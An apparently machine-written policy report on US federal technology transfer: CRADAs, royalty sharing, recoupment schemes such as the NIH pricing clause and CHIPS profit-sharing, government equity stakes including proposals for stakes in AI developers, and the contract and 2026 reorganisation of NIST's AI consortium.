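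Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), both the federal laboratory and its partner can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The partner can also contribute money, which the laboratory can use to hire people beyond its normal staffing limits. The laboratory may not pay the partner, so Sematech, which depended on federal grants, could not have run on a CRADA alone.

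**Licensing inventions.** The company keeps any invention that only its own employees made. If a laboratory employee made or helped make the invention, the company can choose an exclusive license to the laboratory's rights for a particular application, or "field of use", that the two sides agreed on in advance. For the hijacking detector, the field could be as broad as all AI agents or as narrow as agents that handle bank accounts. The laboratory can ask for reasonable compensation "when appropriate", so the license may be free.

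When several companies sign one CRADA, the laboratory has to offer them rights that add up to one exclusive license. It could let one company use the detector in banking and another use it in medicine, or let all of them use it in every field. It doesn't have to make such an offer to a company outside the agreement, even one with more customers who need the detector.

**Keeping rights for the government.** The government and contractors acting on its behalf can use an invention its employees helped make, anywhere in the world and without payment, no matter who gets the license. The government normally gets a similar license to inventions the company made alone. This would let the US center use the detector in its own tests, but not give it to the company's rivals for their products.

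The government can force a company to share an invention that a laboratory employee helped make, but only in exceptional circumstances and only if the company owns the patent or has an exclusive license. The grounds resemble the last three under Bayh-Dole: health or safety, public use requirements, and a broken promise about American manufacturing. Bayh-Dole's first ground has no equivalent here, so a laboratory worried that a company will shelve the invention should address this in the license.

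The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from its partner. It can also protect the project's results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them, and it can exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act during that time. In 2021 Congress added an option to protect results for up to 30 years for technologies, such as nuclear ones, that take much longer to reach the market.

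These rules address one of the Semiconductor Industry Association's worries, that a rival could use the Freedom of Information Act to get a company's secrets. The laboratory must protect information the company brought to the project. It is allowed but not required to protect what the project found, so the partners have to decide how much of those findings to keep secret.

### How a laboratory divides its royalties

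When a company pays royalties for a federal laboratory's invention, the U.S. Code's *Distribution of royalties received by Federal agencies* (2024) gives the inventors the first $2,000 each year and at least 15 percent of the rest. The laboratories keep the remainder, and most of it must go to the one where the invention was made. No one person can receive more than $150,000 a year unless the president approves a larger award.

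For example, suppose a company pays a laboratory $1 million in one year for an invention by two employees, who split their share equally:

1. The inventors get the first $2,000, which leaves $998,000.
2. They also get 15 percent of that, or $149,700.
3. Their total is $151,700, or $75,850 each.
4. The other $848,300 goes to the laboratories.

For a sole inventor, the formula would yield $1,700 more than the cap. With two inventors, the cap starts to limit their payments if the laboratory pays them about 30 percent instead of the minimum 15. Congress last raised the cap in 1996, from $100,000, and inflation has since cut its value by about half.

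The inventors receive royalties on top of their salaries and keep receiving them after they leave the government. This lets them earn a little more than the federal pay scale allows, but only if their inventions sell, so a tester who finds a dangerous flaw gets nothing under the formula.

A laboratory can spend its share of royalties on research, training, licensing costs, exchanges with other laboratories and rewards for staff, including those who work on classified technology. It must spend the money by the end of the second year after the year it received it, and anything left over goes to the Treasury. If the royalties left after paying inventors exceed 5 percent of the agency's budget, the Treasury also takes 75 percent of the excess. Taxpayers therefore benefit mostly through the laboratory's work and seldom through money returned to the general budget.

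### How much royalties bring in

At a royalty of 3 percent, a laboratory would earn $1 million a year only if its licensee sold about $33 million worth of products a year. The $66,596 that NIST earned from all its licenses in fiscal 2024 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Annual Report on Technology Transfer*, 2025) is about a third of one senior technical employee's salary.

NIST's inventors received 47 percent of this money, far more than the minimum of 15 percent. The rule that inventors receive the first $2,000 probably explains much of the difference. NIST's median royalty was $2,038, of which the formula gives the inventors at least $2,005.

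The latest government-wide figures are from fiscal 2020. NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020* (2022) counted 13,271 active CRADAs, of which 8,144 were traditional joint research agreements. The rest served more specialized purposes, such as transferring materials. *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, a report from the federal science statistics agency NCSES, confirms that NIST has published no newer summary.

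Compared with what the government spends on research, royalties are very small:

| | License or royalty income | Research spending | Income per $1,000 of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal laboratories, 2020 | $95.2 million | $64.6 billion | $1.47 |
| NIST, 2024 | $66,596 | About $1.1 billion | 6 cents |
| National Institutes of Health, 2025 | $1.03 billion | About $44 billion | $23 |

The ratios for NIST and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are rough because their spending and income figures come from different years. NIH's income also includes royalties earned by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government spent $167.4 billion on research of all kinds in 2020, more than half of it outside its own laboratories. Its license income was 57 cents per $1,000 of that total.

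NIH is the main exception. Its royalties rose from $63.4 million in 2020 to $704.3 million in 2022, fell to $210.4 million in 2024, and reached $1.03 billion in 2025, according to NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics*. Technology used in COVID-19 vaccines probably explains much of the increase. A laboratory can earn a great deal from a patent required for a very profitable drug, but an agency can't plan its budget around income that varies this much.

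Partners' contributions are worth far more to NIST than its royalties. NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office* lists 234 new CRADAs in fiscal 2025 and $6.3 million in contributions under CRADAs, about 95 times the agency's license income the year before. The number of agreements depends heavily on what NIST counts. Its total of 2,620 active CRADAs in 2024 included testing laboratory accreditations and instrument calibrations, which are services rather than joint research.

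### Why royalties suit AI testing poorly

An institute that tests AI mostly produces methods, data and reports. For example, when the US center's staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, they had nothing to patent and license.

Patents also don't cover a report such as the center's draft guide to measuring uplift. Copyright doesn't protect the guide either, because works that federal employees write as part of their jobs aren't copyrighted in the United States. A developer can therefore copy the guide's methods into its own manual without permission.

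The test questions in DualChem have to stay secret, but an inventor has to describe an invention publicly to get a patent. Some testing software might qualify for a patent, although American courts often reject patents on abstract ideas carried out on an ordinary computer. Even if the software qualified, the patent could take years, and AI models may have beaten the test by then, as they quickly did with Zero Energy.

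Charging for a good test would also discourage people from using it, and would raise little money. If six developers each paid $50,000 a year for a testing method, the royalties would total $300,000. After paying the inventors the minimum, the laboratory would keep $253,300, less than the $350,000 that IFP estimates one technical employee costs. The royalties would also give the center a financial interest in keeping the companies it tests as customers.

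Counting patents and royalties is a bad way to judge an AI institute, and not a very good way to judge other research bodies. GAO cites one researcher's estimate that only half of the companies that do research patent their innovations. Some avoid patenting the most important ones because patents expire. NIST's staff published 985 journal papers in 2024 and reported 77 inventions. NCSES reports that federal employees made about 3,000 contributions that year to software on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

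The hijacking detector would be an exception, since AI companies might pay for it. If the US center developed it under a CRADA, the field of use would matter more than the royalty. With a broad field, the partner could keep a valuable safety tool from its competitors, and the government could intervene only in exceptional circumstances. The center could avoid this by agreeing on a narrow field at the start, before either side knows what the tool will be worth. An AI company might accept a narrow field more readily than a drug company would, because it earns its money from the model, not the detector.

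For most of the center's other work, the rules on data matter more than the rules on patents. Five years is a reasonable time to protect a new material that a company still has to turn into a product, but it is very long for an AI evaluation. If the center had tested GPT-5.6 under a CRADA and kept the results confidential for the full five years, the public could not read them until 2031, when hardly anyone would still be using the model.

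## Government attempts to claim a share of commercial returns

A US federal laboratory earns royalties mostly on inventions its own employees helped make. When a government gives a company money for research, it usually earns nothing from the results except taxes. Some governments have therefore tried recoupment, in which the company repays the public money, or shares its profits, if the work succeeds commercially. Others have asked for lower prices or a stake in the company.

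### Five ways to ask for a return

With a royalty on sales, the company pays a percentage of its revenue from the funded product until it has repaid the grant. Payment starts with the first sale, even if the company is still losing money. The government has to know which products use the research it funded. A company can avoid paying by putting the research into a product it describes as unrelated, or by selling the technology to a foreign firm that owes the government nothing.

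A conditional loan comes due only when the project reaches an agreed measure of success, such as $50 million in sales. The company then owes the whole amount. It is fairly easy to check whether a project has passed the threshold, but a company just below the threshold has a good reason to stay there. The company could also avoid repayment by declaring the project a failure and starting a similar one with its own money.

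A price cap benefits customers instead of the treasury. It takes effect when the product goes on sale, and someone has to decide what price is fair, which may require examining the company's costs. A company that dislikes the cap can refuse to join the project or charge more for something it sells alongside the product.

Under a profit-sharing agreement, the company forecasts its profits when it applies for the grant and later pays the government part of anything above the forecast. Profits are easier to hide than sales, since the company can charge the project for head-office costs or sell its output cheaply to a subsidiary. The company can also reduce its payments by submitting an optimistic forecast, although an applicant that predicts huge profits will struggle to justify a subsidy.

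An equity stake makes the government a part-owner of the company, with cash coming from dividends or from selling its shares. Nobody has to work out which product sales came from which research. The company can still reduce the government's return by developing the product in a separate business that the government doesn't own.

### One grant, three outcomes

Suppose a government gives a small company $10 million for its only project. A modest success brings in $100 million in total sales and $20 million in profit, and a great success brings in $2 billion and $400 million. The terms, leaving out interest, are:

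- a 4 percent royalty until the company has repaid $10 million;
- a $10 million loan, due once sales pass $50 million;
- a price 10 percent below what the company would have charged;
- half of any profit above a forecast of $20 million, up to 75 percent of the grant;
- a 10 percent stake in the company, which is worth as much as its total profit.

| Instrument | Project fails | Modest success | Great success |
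|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | Nothing | $4 million | $10 million |
| Conditional loan | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Price cap (saved by customers) | Nothing | $10 million | $200 million |
| Profit share | Nothing | Nothing | $7.5 million |
| Equity stake | Nothing | $2 million | $40 million |

Suppose the government spends $100 million on ten such grants, of which seven fail, two succeed modestly and one succeeds greatly. It gets back $7.5 million from profit-sharing, $18 million from royalties, $30 million from loans or $44 million from equity. Nearly all of the equity return comes from one company, so a government that made only a few grants could easily get nothing.

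Taxes could bring in more than any of these. At the US corporate rate of 21 percent, the three successful companies would pay about $92 million on their profits without any special terms. Some of that isn't additional revenue, because investors would otherwise have put their money into other taxable businesses, but this tax revenue helps explain why many governments don't seek recoupment.

The terms also affect which companies apply. A company confident of great success would rather repay a $10 million loan than give up shares worth $40 million, while one that expects modest success would rather give up the shares. A government that offers only equity funding may therefore attract the weaker projects. The price cap looks best in the table only because the table leaves out the possibility that the company declines to take part.

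### Israel's grants and two consortia

Israel has long used royalties. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, gives start-ups grants for research done in Israel. A company owes nothing unless its project earns revenue, in which case it pays 3 to 5 percent of that revenue each year until it has repaid the grant with interest. At 4 percent, a company with a $10 million grant would need $250 million in sales to repay it, before interest.

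Israel's rules address the obvious ways to avoid paying royalties. According to an older guide, vLex's *Overview Of Israel's R&D Law And Funding*, companies owe royalties on the funded product, on related services, and on later products they develop from the funded technology with their own money. They must file regular reports, and employees often have to record their time on each project. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande says a company also needs written consent to sell the technology or license it exclusively, and must normally keep production in Israel for five years.

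A company that moves the technology abroad has to pay more. A formula sets the amount based on the grant, the sale price and the company's research spending. The minimum is the grant plus interest, minus royalties already paid. The maximum is six times the grant plus interest, or three times the grant plus interest if the buyer keeps the research jobs in Israel for at least three years. So a foreign buyer of a start-up with a $10 million grant might have to pay up to $60 million before interest, or up to $30 million if it kept the jobs.

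Most repayments are much smaller. The median repayment by start-ups that transferred technology abroad between 2005 and 2024 was less than one and a half times the grant. That figure covers only companies with something worth transferring, so it doesn't measure how much of its total spending Israel recovers. The higher maximum may still put off buyers who can't tell in advance what they will owe. The authority also lets a company grant nonexclusive licenses abroad and make payments from the income as it comes in. If the grant covered a quarter of the research costs, the authority would take a quarter of the license income until the payments reached the same maximum.

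Governments find it harder to recoup their money when they fund a consortium. If five chipmakers develop a better way of drawing circuits, it may slightly improve every chip they make. A royalty on all those chips would be far too much, but nobody can say exactly which sales the method added.

The Japanese government financed its 43 percent of the VLSI project, about $124 million, with loans instead of grants. This suggests that it wanted the money back, but it is unclear how much the companies repaid, or whether they had to repay only if they succeeded. It is also unclear whether the US Advanced Battery Consortium had repayment terms and, if so, what they were. In 1991 the Energy Department joined the consortium, which had a four-year budget of $260 million, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

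### The NIH pricing clause

AZT, an early AIDS drug, cost between $8,000 and $10,000 a year when Burroughs Wellcome began selling it. The company had built on earlier work at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, so patients were paying a high price for a drug that taxpayers had helped create. Burroughs Wellcome lowered the price under public pressure. In 1989 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, began requiring a pricing clause in every CRADA, although the AZT research was not done under one. The policy set no pricing formula, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Agency Drops Reasonable-Price Rule on Shared-Research Drugs*.

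The NIH policy called for "a reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. A company with an exclusive license might have to provide evidence that its price met this standard. But the company had to pay for clinical trials without knowing what price NIH would accept years later.

NIH director Harold Varmus dropped the clause in April 1995 after a year-long review. NIH announced that it had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without giving the public anything in return. Opponents of price controls have cited the episode ever since. In 2021, a group called Conservatives for Property Rights pointed out that NIH signed 42 CRADAs in 1989, an average of 32 a year over the next six years, 87 in 1996, and 153 in 1997.

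Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, objects that most of the new agreements were of a different kind. NIH introduced "materials" CRADAs in 1996, and they resemble the agreements that laboratories use to send each other research materials. Love's data, which come from NIH, separate the two kinds:

| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total |
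|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990–1995, yearly average | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

Love is right that most of the jump came from the new category. NIH signed the same number of standard CRADAs in 1997 as in 1995, the last year of the clause. But 1997 is the year that best supports this argument. From 1996 to 2000, NIH averaged 40 standard agreements a year, a quarter more than under the clause.

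Even this smaller rise may have had other causes. NIH's budget was growing quickly, and the number of standard CRADAs per $1 billion of it fell from about 3.3 in 1990–1995 to 2.8 in 1996–2000. An index of biotechnology shares lost half its value during 1993 and 1994, then recovered most of the loss over the next two years, so more companies could afford new partnerships just as NIH dropped the clause. The number of standard CRADAs later fell to 22 in 2006, fewer than in any year the clause was in force.

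The number of agreements is inconclusive evidence, because one agreement with a large company can be worth more than several small ones. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported at the time that Merck was understood to have told NIH it would not sign CRADAs with pricing clauses. An NIH researcher described an agreement that Pfizer would join only if NIH removed the clause. Both companies had an interest in making the clause look harmful, but their refusals still did harm if NIH lost the research.

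The people NIH consulted disagreed about whether to abolish the clause. Its first forum, in July 1994, mainly gave drug and biotechnology companies a chance to object, according to testimony in KEI's *Pricing of Drugs Developed with Public Funds* (1994). KEI, where Love works, campaigns for cheaper medicines. A second forum that September included patients and consumer groups and was sharply divided. BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy* describes a possible compromise in which NIH would apply the clause selectively, depending on the risk a company was taking, and exempt rare diseases.

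So the clause probably drove away some partners, though far fewer than the totals for 1996 and 1997 imply. The vagueness of "reasonable" may have deterred companies as much as the idea of limiting prices. If NIH had specified a maximum price, companies could at least have calculated whether a project was worthwhile.

### Profit-sharing in the CHIPS Act awards

The Commerce Department tried a more precise rule when it began subsidizing chip factories under the CHIPS Act. NIST's funding notice, *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), required a company that received more than $150 million in direct funding to share cash flows or returns above its own projections, once they passed a threshold set in its award. According to ITPro's *Chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act funding ordered to share profits with US government*, the government's share could not exceed 75 percent of the award, the details could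 vary by project, and the department could waive the requirement in exceptional cases.

A company with a $1 billion award would therefore never owe more than $750 million, and would owe nothing if its factory did about as well as expected. The department did not expect to collect much unless a project far exceeded its forecast. Profit-sharing on these terms lets taxpayers recover part of a subsidy when the company turns out to be very profitable, but it is a poor way to raise money. Anything the department collected was to go back into the CHIPS program.

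The profit-sharing rule stopped applying to its most prominent test case, Intel, in August 2025, when the government took a stake in the chipmaker. Intel had already received $2.2 billion under profit-sharing and clawback terms, the latter allowing the government to take money back if the company broke its promises. The new deal gave Intel another $8.9 billion in return for shares and removed both terms, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

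The change has been very profitable on paper. The government's stake of about 9.9 percent was worth $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after the share price fell, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. If the profit-sharing terms had applied to the entire $11.1 billion, the government could have collected at most $8.3 billion.

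The clawback gave Intel a reason to build the factories that the CHIPS money was meant to support. But the government's shares can rise for reasons unrelated to those factories, and the government would keep the gain even if Intel never finished them. The government would also need to sell the shares to turn the $41 billion into cash, and a large sale could push the price down.

### Lutnick's claim on university royalties

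Commerce Secretary Lutnick also wanted the government to get a larger share of the returns from university research, although the Bayh-Dole Act lets universities keep the royalties. In a September 2025 interview with Axios, he complained that scientists and universities got the patents while the government, which he said had put in $50 billion, got "zero" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Government Taking a Cut of University Royalties Would Threaten Bayh-Dole’s ROI* (2025)). He proposed that taxpayers receive half.

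The case for the government taking a share of commercial returns is that an investor who paid for all of a company's research would expect part of the profit. Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*, reports that Lutnick wanted agreements with a few universities first and then a "master deal" covering the rest. Lutnick suggested that the money would pay for Social Security.

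*Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (Chan and Tierney, 2026) argues that a government with a share of the royalties would have a reason to help universities bring patent lawsuits, which are expensive. The government might share the costs, involve the Justice Department or put pressure on infringers abroad. Licensees might then pay more for patents they expected to hold up in court, so universities could end up with a smaller share of a larger sum. Chan and Tierney are lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, which handles major litigation and could benefit from more of these cases.

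They describe four ways of doing it:

1. Agencies could put royalty-sharing terms into new grants, but the money might take decades to arrive.
2. Congress could change the law, which they think would be hard to achieve.
3. An agency could use its march-in rights and share the proceeds, which no agency has ever done.
4. Universities could volunteer in exchange for help with enforcement.

They consider the voluntary version the most practical. It would also be the fairest test of their argument, since universities would join only if the government's help was worth giving up half their royalties.

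The first argument against the plan is that it would raise little money. *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* (IPWatchdog, 2026) reports that academic institutions earned about $3.6 billion in royalties in 2023. Half of that is $1.8 billion, which matches the estimate in *Patent proposal by Lutnick could cost universities $1.8 billion, expert warns* (Ritti, 2025). The federal deficit Lutnick wanted to reduce was about $2 trillion, so the plan would cover less than 0.1 percent of it.

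Even $1.8 billion is probably too high, because the federal government pays for only 55 percent of academic research. If federally funded work earned a proportional share of royalties, the government's half would be about $1 billion a year, or about 1.5 cents for every dollar it now spends on academic research.

Five universities with especially valuable patents earn nearly half a billion dollars a year between them, but most universities spend more on licensing than they make from it. If the government took half their royalties, some might close their licensing offices and leave inventions unused. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimates that the government already receives 20 times as much in tax from university research parks as it would from half the royalties. This comparison favors the present system, because many companies in those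 parks would pay tax somewhere even without a university patent. But the current arrangement would be worth keeping even if royalties accounted for only a small part of that tax.

The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025) adds that Congress considered and dropped a similar idea when it wrote the Act, and that agencies had concluded a repayment rule would discourage licensing. Nobody seems to have produced new evidence that the agencies were wrong, though the rules of 1980 need not be right forever.

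Most of the people making these arguments have a stake in the outcome or a longstanding position on patents. Universities would lose money. The coalition exists to defend the Act, and its executive director, Joseph Allen, also writes for IPWatchdog, a website about patent law. Another critic, the Council for Innovation Promotion, campaigns for strong intellectual property rights and is chaired by two former heads of the patent office, according to C4IP (2025). Lutnick's department would gain revenue, and he was already threatening Harvard's patents during the administration's wider fight with the university.

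Some academics also dislike the Bayh-Dole system, but for reasons that do little to support Lutnick's case. They argue that exclusive licenses keep other scientists from using discoveries and that universities chase profits. The government could address this by requiring universities to share more inventions freely. If it took half the royalties instead, it would have its own reason to prefer expensive exclusive licenses.

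The proposal has not become a general rule. The administration's settlements with Columbia and Brown did not mention patents. NIST can ask for royalties on its chip research awards, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) advised applicants that the Commerce Department might want equity too. In February 2026, Lutnick said that a separate plan to charge patent owners according to the value of their patents was "not going anywhere" (quoted in UC Irvine's *Fed Update*, 2026). In October 2026, Allen's *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* still argued against running federal research like a venture fund.

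### The government as shareholder

While the royalty plan stalled, the administration bought shares in dozens of companies. By mid-2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department had announced 17 of them. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals in October, including deals for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cited a count of 41 companies by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

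Many of these deals are with technology companies. The Journal listed 14 in semiconductors and nine in quantum computing. The largest quantum deal was a $1 billion commitment to IBM, and most of the quantum deals had not yet closed. The government also agreed to put $150 million into xLight, which makes lasers for chip production.

Supporters see the stakes as a way to secure supplies of chips and minerals while sharing in any profit. The main objection is that the government also regulates these companies, buys from them and awards permits to their competitors. Tad DeHaven of Cato compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Cato opposes most government intervention in business, but some Democrats share this concern and have asked for documents about several of the deals.

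President Trump's own investments make the conflict of interest worse. Fortune reported that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's purchase sharply raised the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets.

Outsiders can follow Intel's share price, but private companies such as xLight have no public share price and file no public accounts with the securities regulator. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the government's portfolio has many dealmakers and no chief investment officer.

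The legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department has relied on the CHIPS Act for more than a dozen chip and quantum deals, and the Cato Institute's *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* calls the authority for the government's deals "murky". In June 2026, a Senate defense bill would have written the Pentagon's power to hold equity into law (DeHaven, *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, 2026), while another Senate bill would make the government sell its stakes and use the money to pay down its debt (Quiver Quantitative, *S. 4798*, 2026).

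### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

The proposals for AI companies go beyond recoupment, because the public would receive shares without having funded a particular piece of research. Supporters argue that the public has contributed in other ways, including public data, earlier research and infrastructure.

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas it described as early and exploratory. One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. By June, officials had held preliminary talks with large AI companies about handing over shares voluntarily, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). Trump told reporters that the public might receive "pieces" of the companies.

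Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a much more aggressive plan on 18 June. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax, which the largest AI companies would pay in stock. At current valuations the fund would hold about $7 trillion, and a 5 percent annual dividend would give each American a little over $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

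According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics. To stop companies from hiding their AI work inside a larger business, the bill would require them to separate it within 90 days. A company that refused to hand over its shares would still owe them, plus a penalty of only $1 million.

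Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested a smaller version, in which each leading AI developer would give 5 percent of its equity to a public fund (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that his proposal would not include the board seats Sanders wanted. The fund might resemble Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

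OpenAI had its own reasons to offer the government a 5 percent stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and it had just delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. At a $1 trillion valuation, the stake would be worth $50 billion. If the stake paid 5 percent a year, each American would get about $7 annually. OpenAI might consider the stake a reasonable price for better relations with the administration. If its rivals also had to give up 5 percent, OpenAI wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

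Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend" that the government would fund by taxing AI companies. This would give the public a share of the money without making the government a shareholder, but the revenue would depend on the companies making taxable profits. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the administration. Trump said "I might" when TIME asked him about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview around the beginning of October, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government does not appear to have taken a stake in either company by early December.

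If the government took shares in AI companies, it would matter a great deal which agency held them. The Commerce Department has made more of the equity deals than any other agency, and it also houses the US center. If it held OpenAI's shares, the center's staff would be testing products in which their own department had a financial stake, and a bad result could cost the department billions of dollars. A separate fund with no say over AI policy would reduce this conflict, but the president could still benefit politically from a rising dividend while deciding whether to delay a model. A tax would create a weaker version of the same conflict, since the government already wants the industry to grow and pay more tax.

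## The agreements behind today's AI research consortia

Under the contract that the first members of NIST's AI consortium signed, inventions from the joint work go into the public domain. Neither the government nor a company can charge for them, so the consortium avoided the argument over commercial returns.

The consortium began as a companion to what is now the US center. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited any organization that could contribute expertise, data, models or products, and promised that the work would be "open and transparent". NIST (2024) listed the first members the following February. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, the evaluation group Apollo Research and, provisionally, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Membership later grew from about 200 to more than 280.

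### The 2023 contract

Each member signs a CRADA with NIST, although NIST can make a separate agreement with an organization that the law bars from signing one.

Members pay $1,000 a year. If 290 members paid, NIST would collect $290,000, which is less than IFP's estimate of what one technical employee costs the government. Sematech's smallest members paid at least $1 million. A low fee lets in charities and university departments, but it can't finance much research, and it won't stop a company from joining just to monitor the others.

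Members also have to contribute work, so that they don't use the results without helping to produce them. NIST's founding notice allowed many kinds of contribution, including technical expertise, models, data, infrastructure and space for workshops. A large AI developer could probably meet this requirement by sending two people to meetings.

NIST has the final say over the consortium's research. Decisions by consensus would be very slow with almost 300 members, including direct competitors and groups that campaign against other members. But giving NIST control reverses GAO's first lesson from Sematech, that companies should lead and pay at least half the cost. A member that dislikes the consortium's direction can do little except leave, and it would not lose much by doing so.

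Members and NIST exchange the results of the joint work. Each member has 30 days to check a joint publication for secrets before it comes out. Without this check, a company would hesitate to let anyone else use its data. The check can delay publication by up to a month, and a company that misses a secret can't undo the disclosure. Since the check is for secrets, it isn't meant to let a company block a result that makes its product look bad.

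The rule on members' own publications is stricter, since they may publish their results only after NIST has published. This stops a company from releasing only the favorable part of a study while NIST is still checking the rest. But if a university team finishes its part in January and NIST publishes in October, the team has to wait nine months, during which developers may have replaced every model it tested. If NIST never publishes, on a literal reading the team can't either. That would matter most to academics, whose careers depend on publishing, and to advocacy groups that joined to inform the public.

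Inventions go into the public domain, and members decline licenses to them. An ordinary CRADA would let a company choose an exclusive license to a laboratory's share of a joint invention. Giving up that option prevents a member from steering the group toward a test it has patented and then charging everyone who uses it. It also avoids the intellectual property negotiations that, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, often delay new consortia.

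The rule gives members no commercial reason to bring a valuable idea. If a member had half-finished the tool for detecting hijacked AI agents, finishing it in the consortium would hand it to every competitor, including those that never joined. The company would do better to finish it alone or sign a separate CRADA with the US center. The rule matters little for a template that describes a dataset, because nobody was going to sell the template.

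The contract makes an exception for contractors' inventions, probably because contractors often have their own rights under Bayh-Dole, which two other parties can't sign away. As a result, if a contractor wrote the most important piece of software in a project, it might own a patent that the members had expected to be free to use.

Finally, the contract leaves tests of specific models that raise national security concerns to separate agreements. Few developers would show an unreleased model's weaknesses to a group that includes their competitors. According to a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), memoranda of understanding with frontier developers cover access to their models, and waive the terms of service so that the US center's staff can try to break the safeguards. CRADAs and data agreements, including the consortium's, cover things like private tests and proprietary data. The consortium's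 members therefore work on how to measure dangerous capabilities but may not see the most important measurements.

### What the members have produced

There is little public evidence that the consortium finished anything in its first two years. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of open and transparent work.

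There are a few traces of the consortium's work. In 2026, NIST said it was restarting the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security. By March 2026, NIST had also published outlines of two "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it plans to give to the private bodies that write the final ones. One covers testing AI systems and the other covers documenting datasets and models. The consortium now has task groups on both subjects, but it is unclear how much its members contributed to the outlines.

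The US center's best-documented joint product, the DualChem test, came from its partnership with one company. A small team with a specific agreement could choose the questions and keep them secret, which would be much harder with 290 organizations.

The members may still have benefited in ways that left little public record, such as conversations among engineers. GAO asked Sematech's members whether their consortium had helped, but nobody seems to have asked the members of this one. The Senate bill that would require such a consortium would at least make NIST report each year on what members had contributed.

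### The changes of 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, widened its scope and invited new members. NIST described the new emphasis as measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. The six task groups divide the work as follows:

| Task group | What it works on |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Draft standards for checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use |
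| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing an AI system's risks and impacts |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in how people evaluate AI |
| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, with the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
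| Chemical and biological security | New approaches to measuring AI's relevance to chemical and biological risks |

Rivals can sensibly cooperate on these subjects. If two developers describe their datasets in the same format, neither loses customers as a result, and both save time when a buyer asks for the information.

The list of expertise NIST wants has changed more than the task groups suggest. The 2023 notice listed 17 areas, while the NIST joining page, updated in October 2026, lists 11. Safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods are gone, and security vulnerabilities are new. The page also uses "super intelligence" throughout, following Trump's order. It still describes the consortium as a hub for working together, but omits the words "open and transparent" from the 2023 description. The complete list of activities is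 available only to members.

The work has probably changed less than the vocabulary. Studying how models respond to attacks, for example, is still red-teaming. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists the focus areas in the May notice, which range from health care and farming to secure data centers and authenticating digital content. It also reports that NIST may set up separate groups for national security research and choose their members at its sole discretion. This would let some members join work that the 2023 contract kept out of the consortium.

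Existing members don't have to reapply, but NIST's announcement said they must sign an amendment to their contracts. The summary of the official notice said only that they "may be asked" to (NIST, 2026). By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member whose contract was still active, and it expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August.

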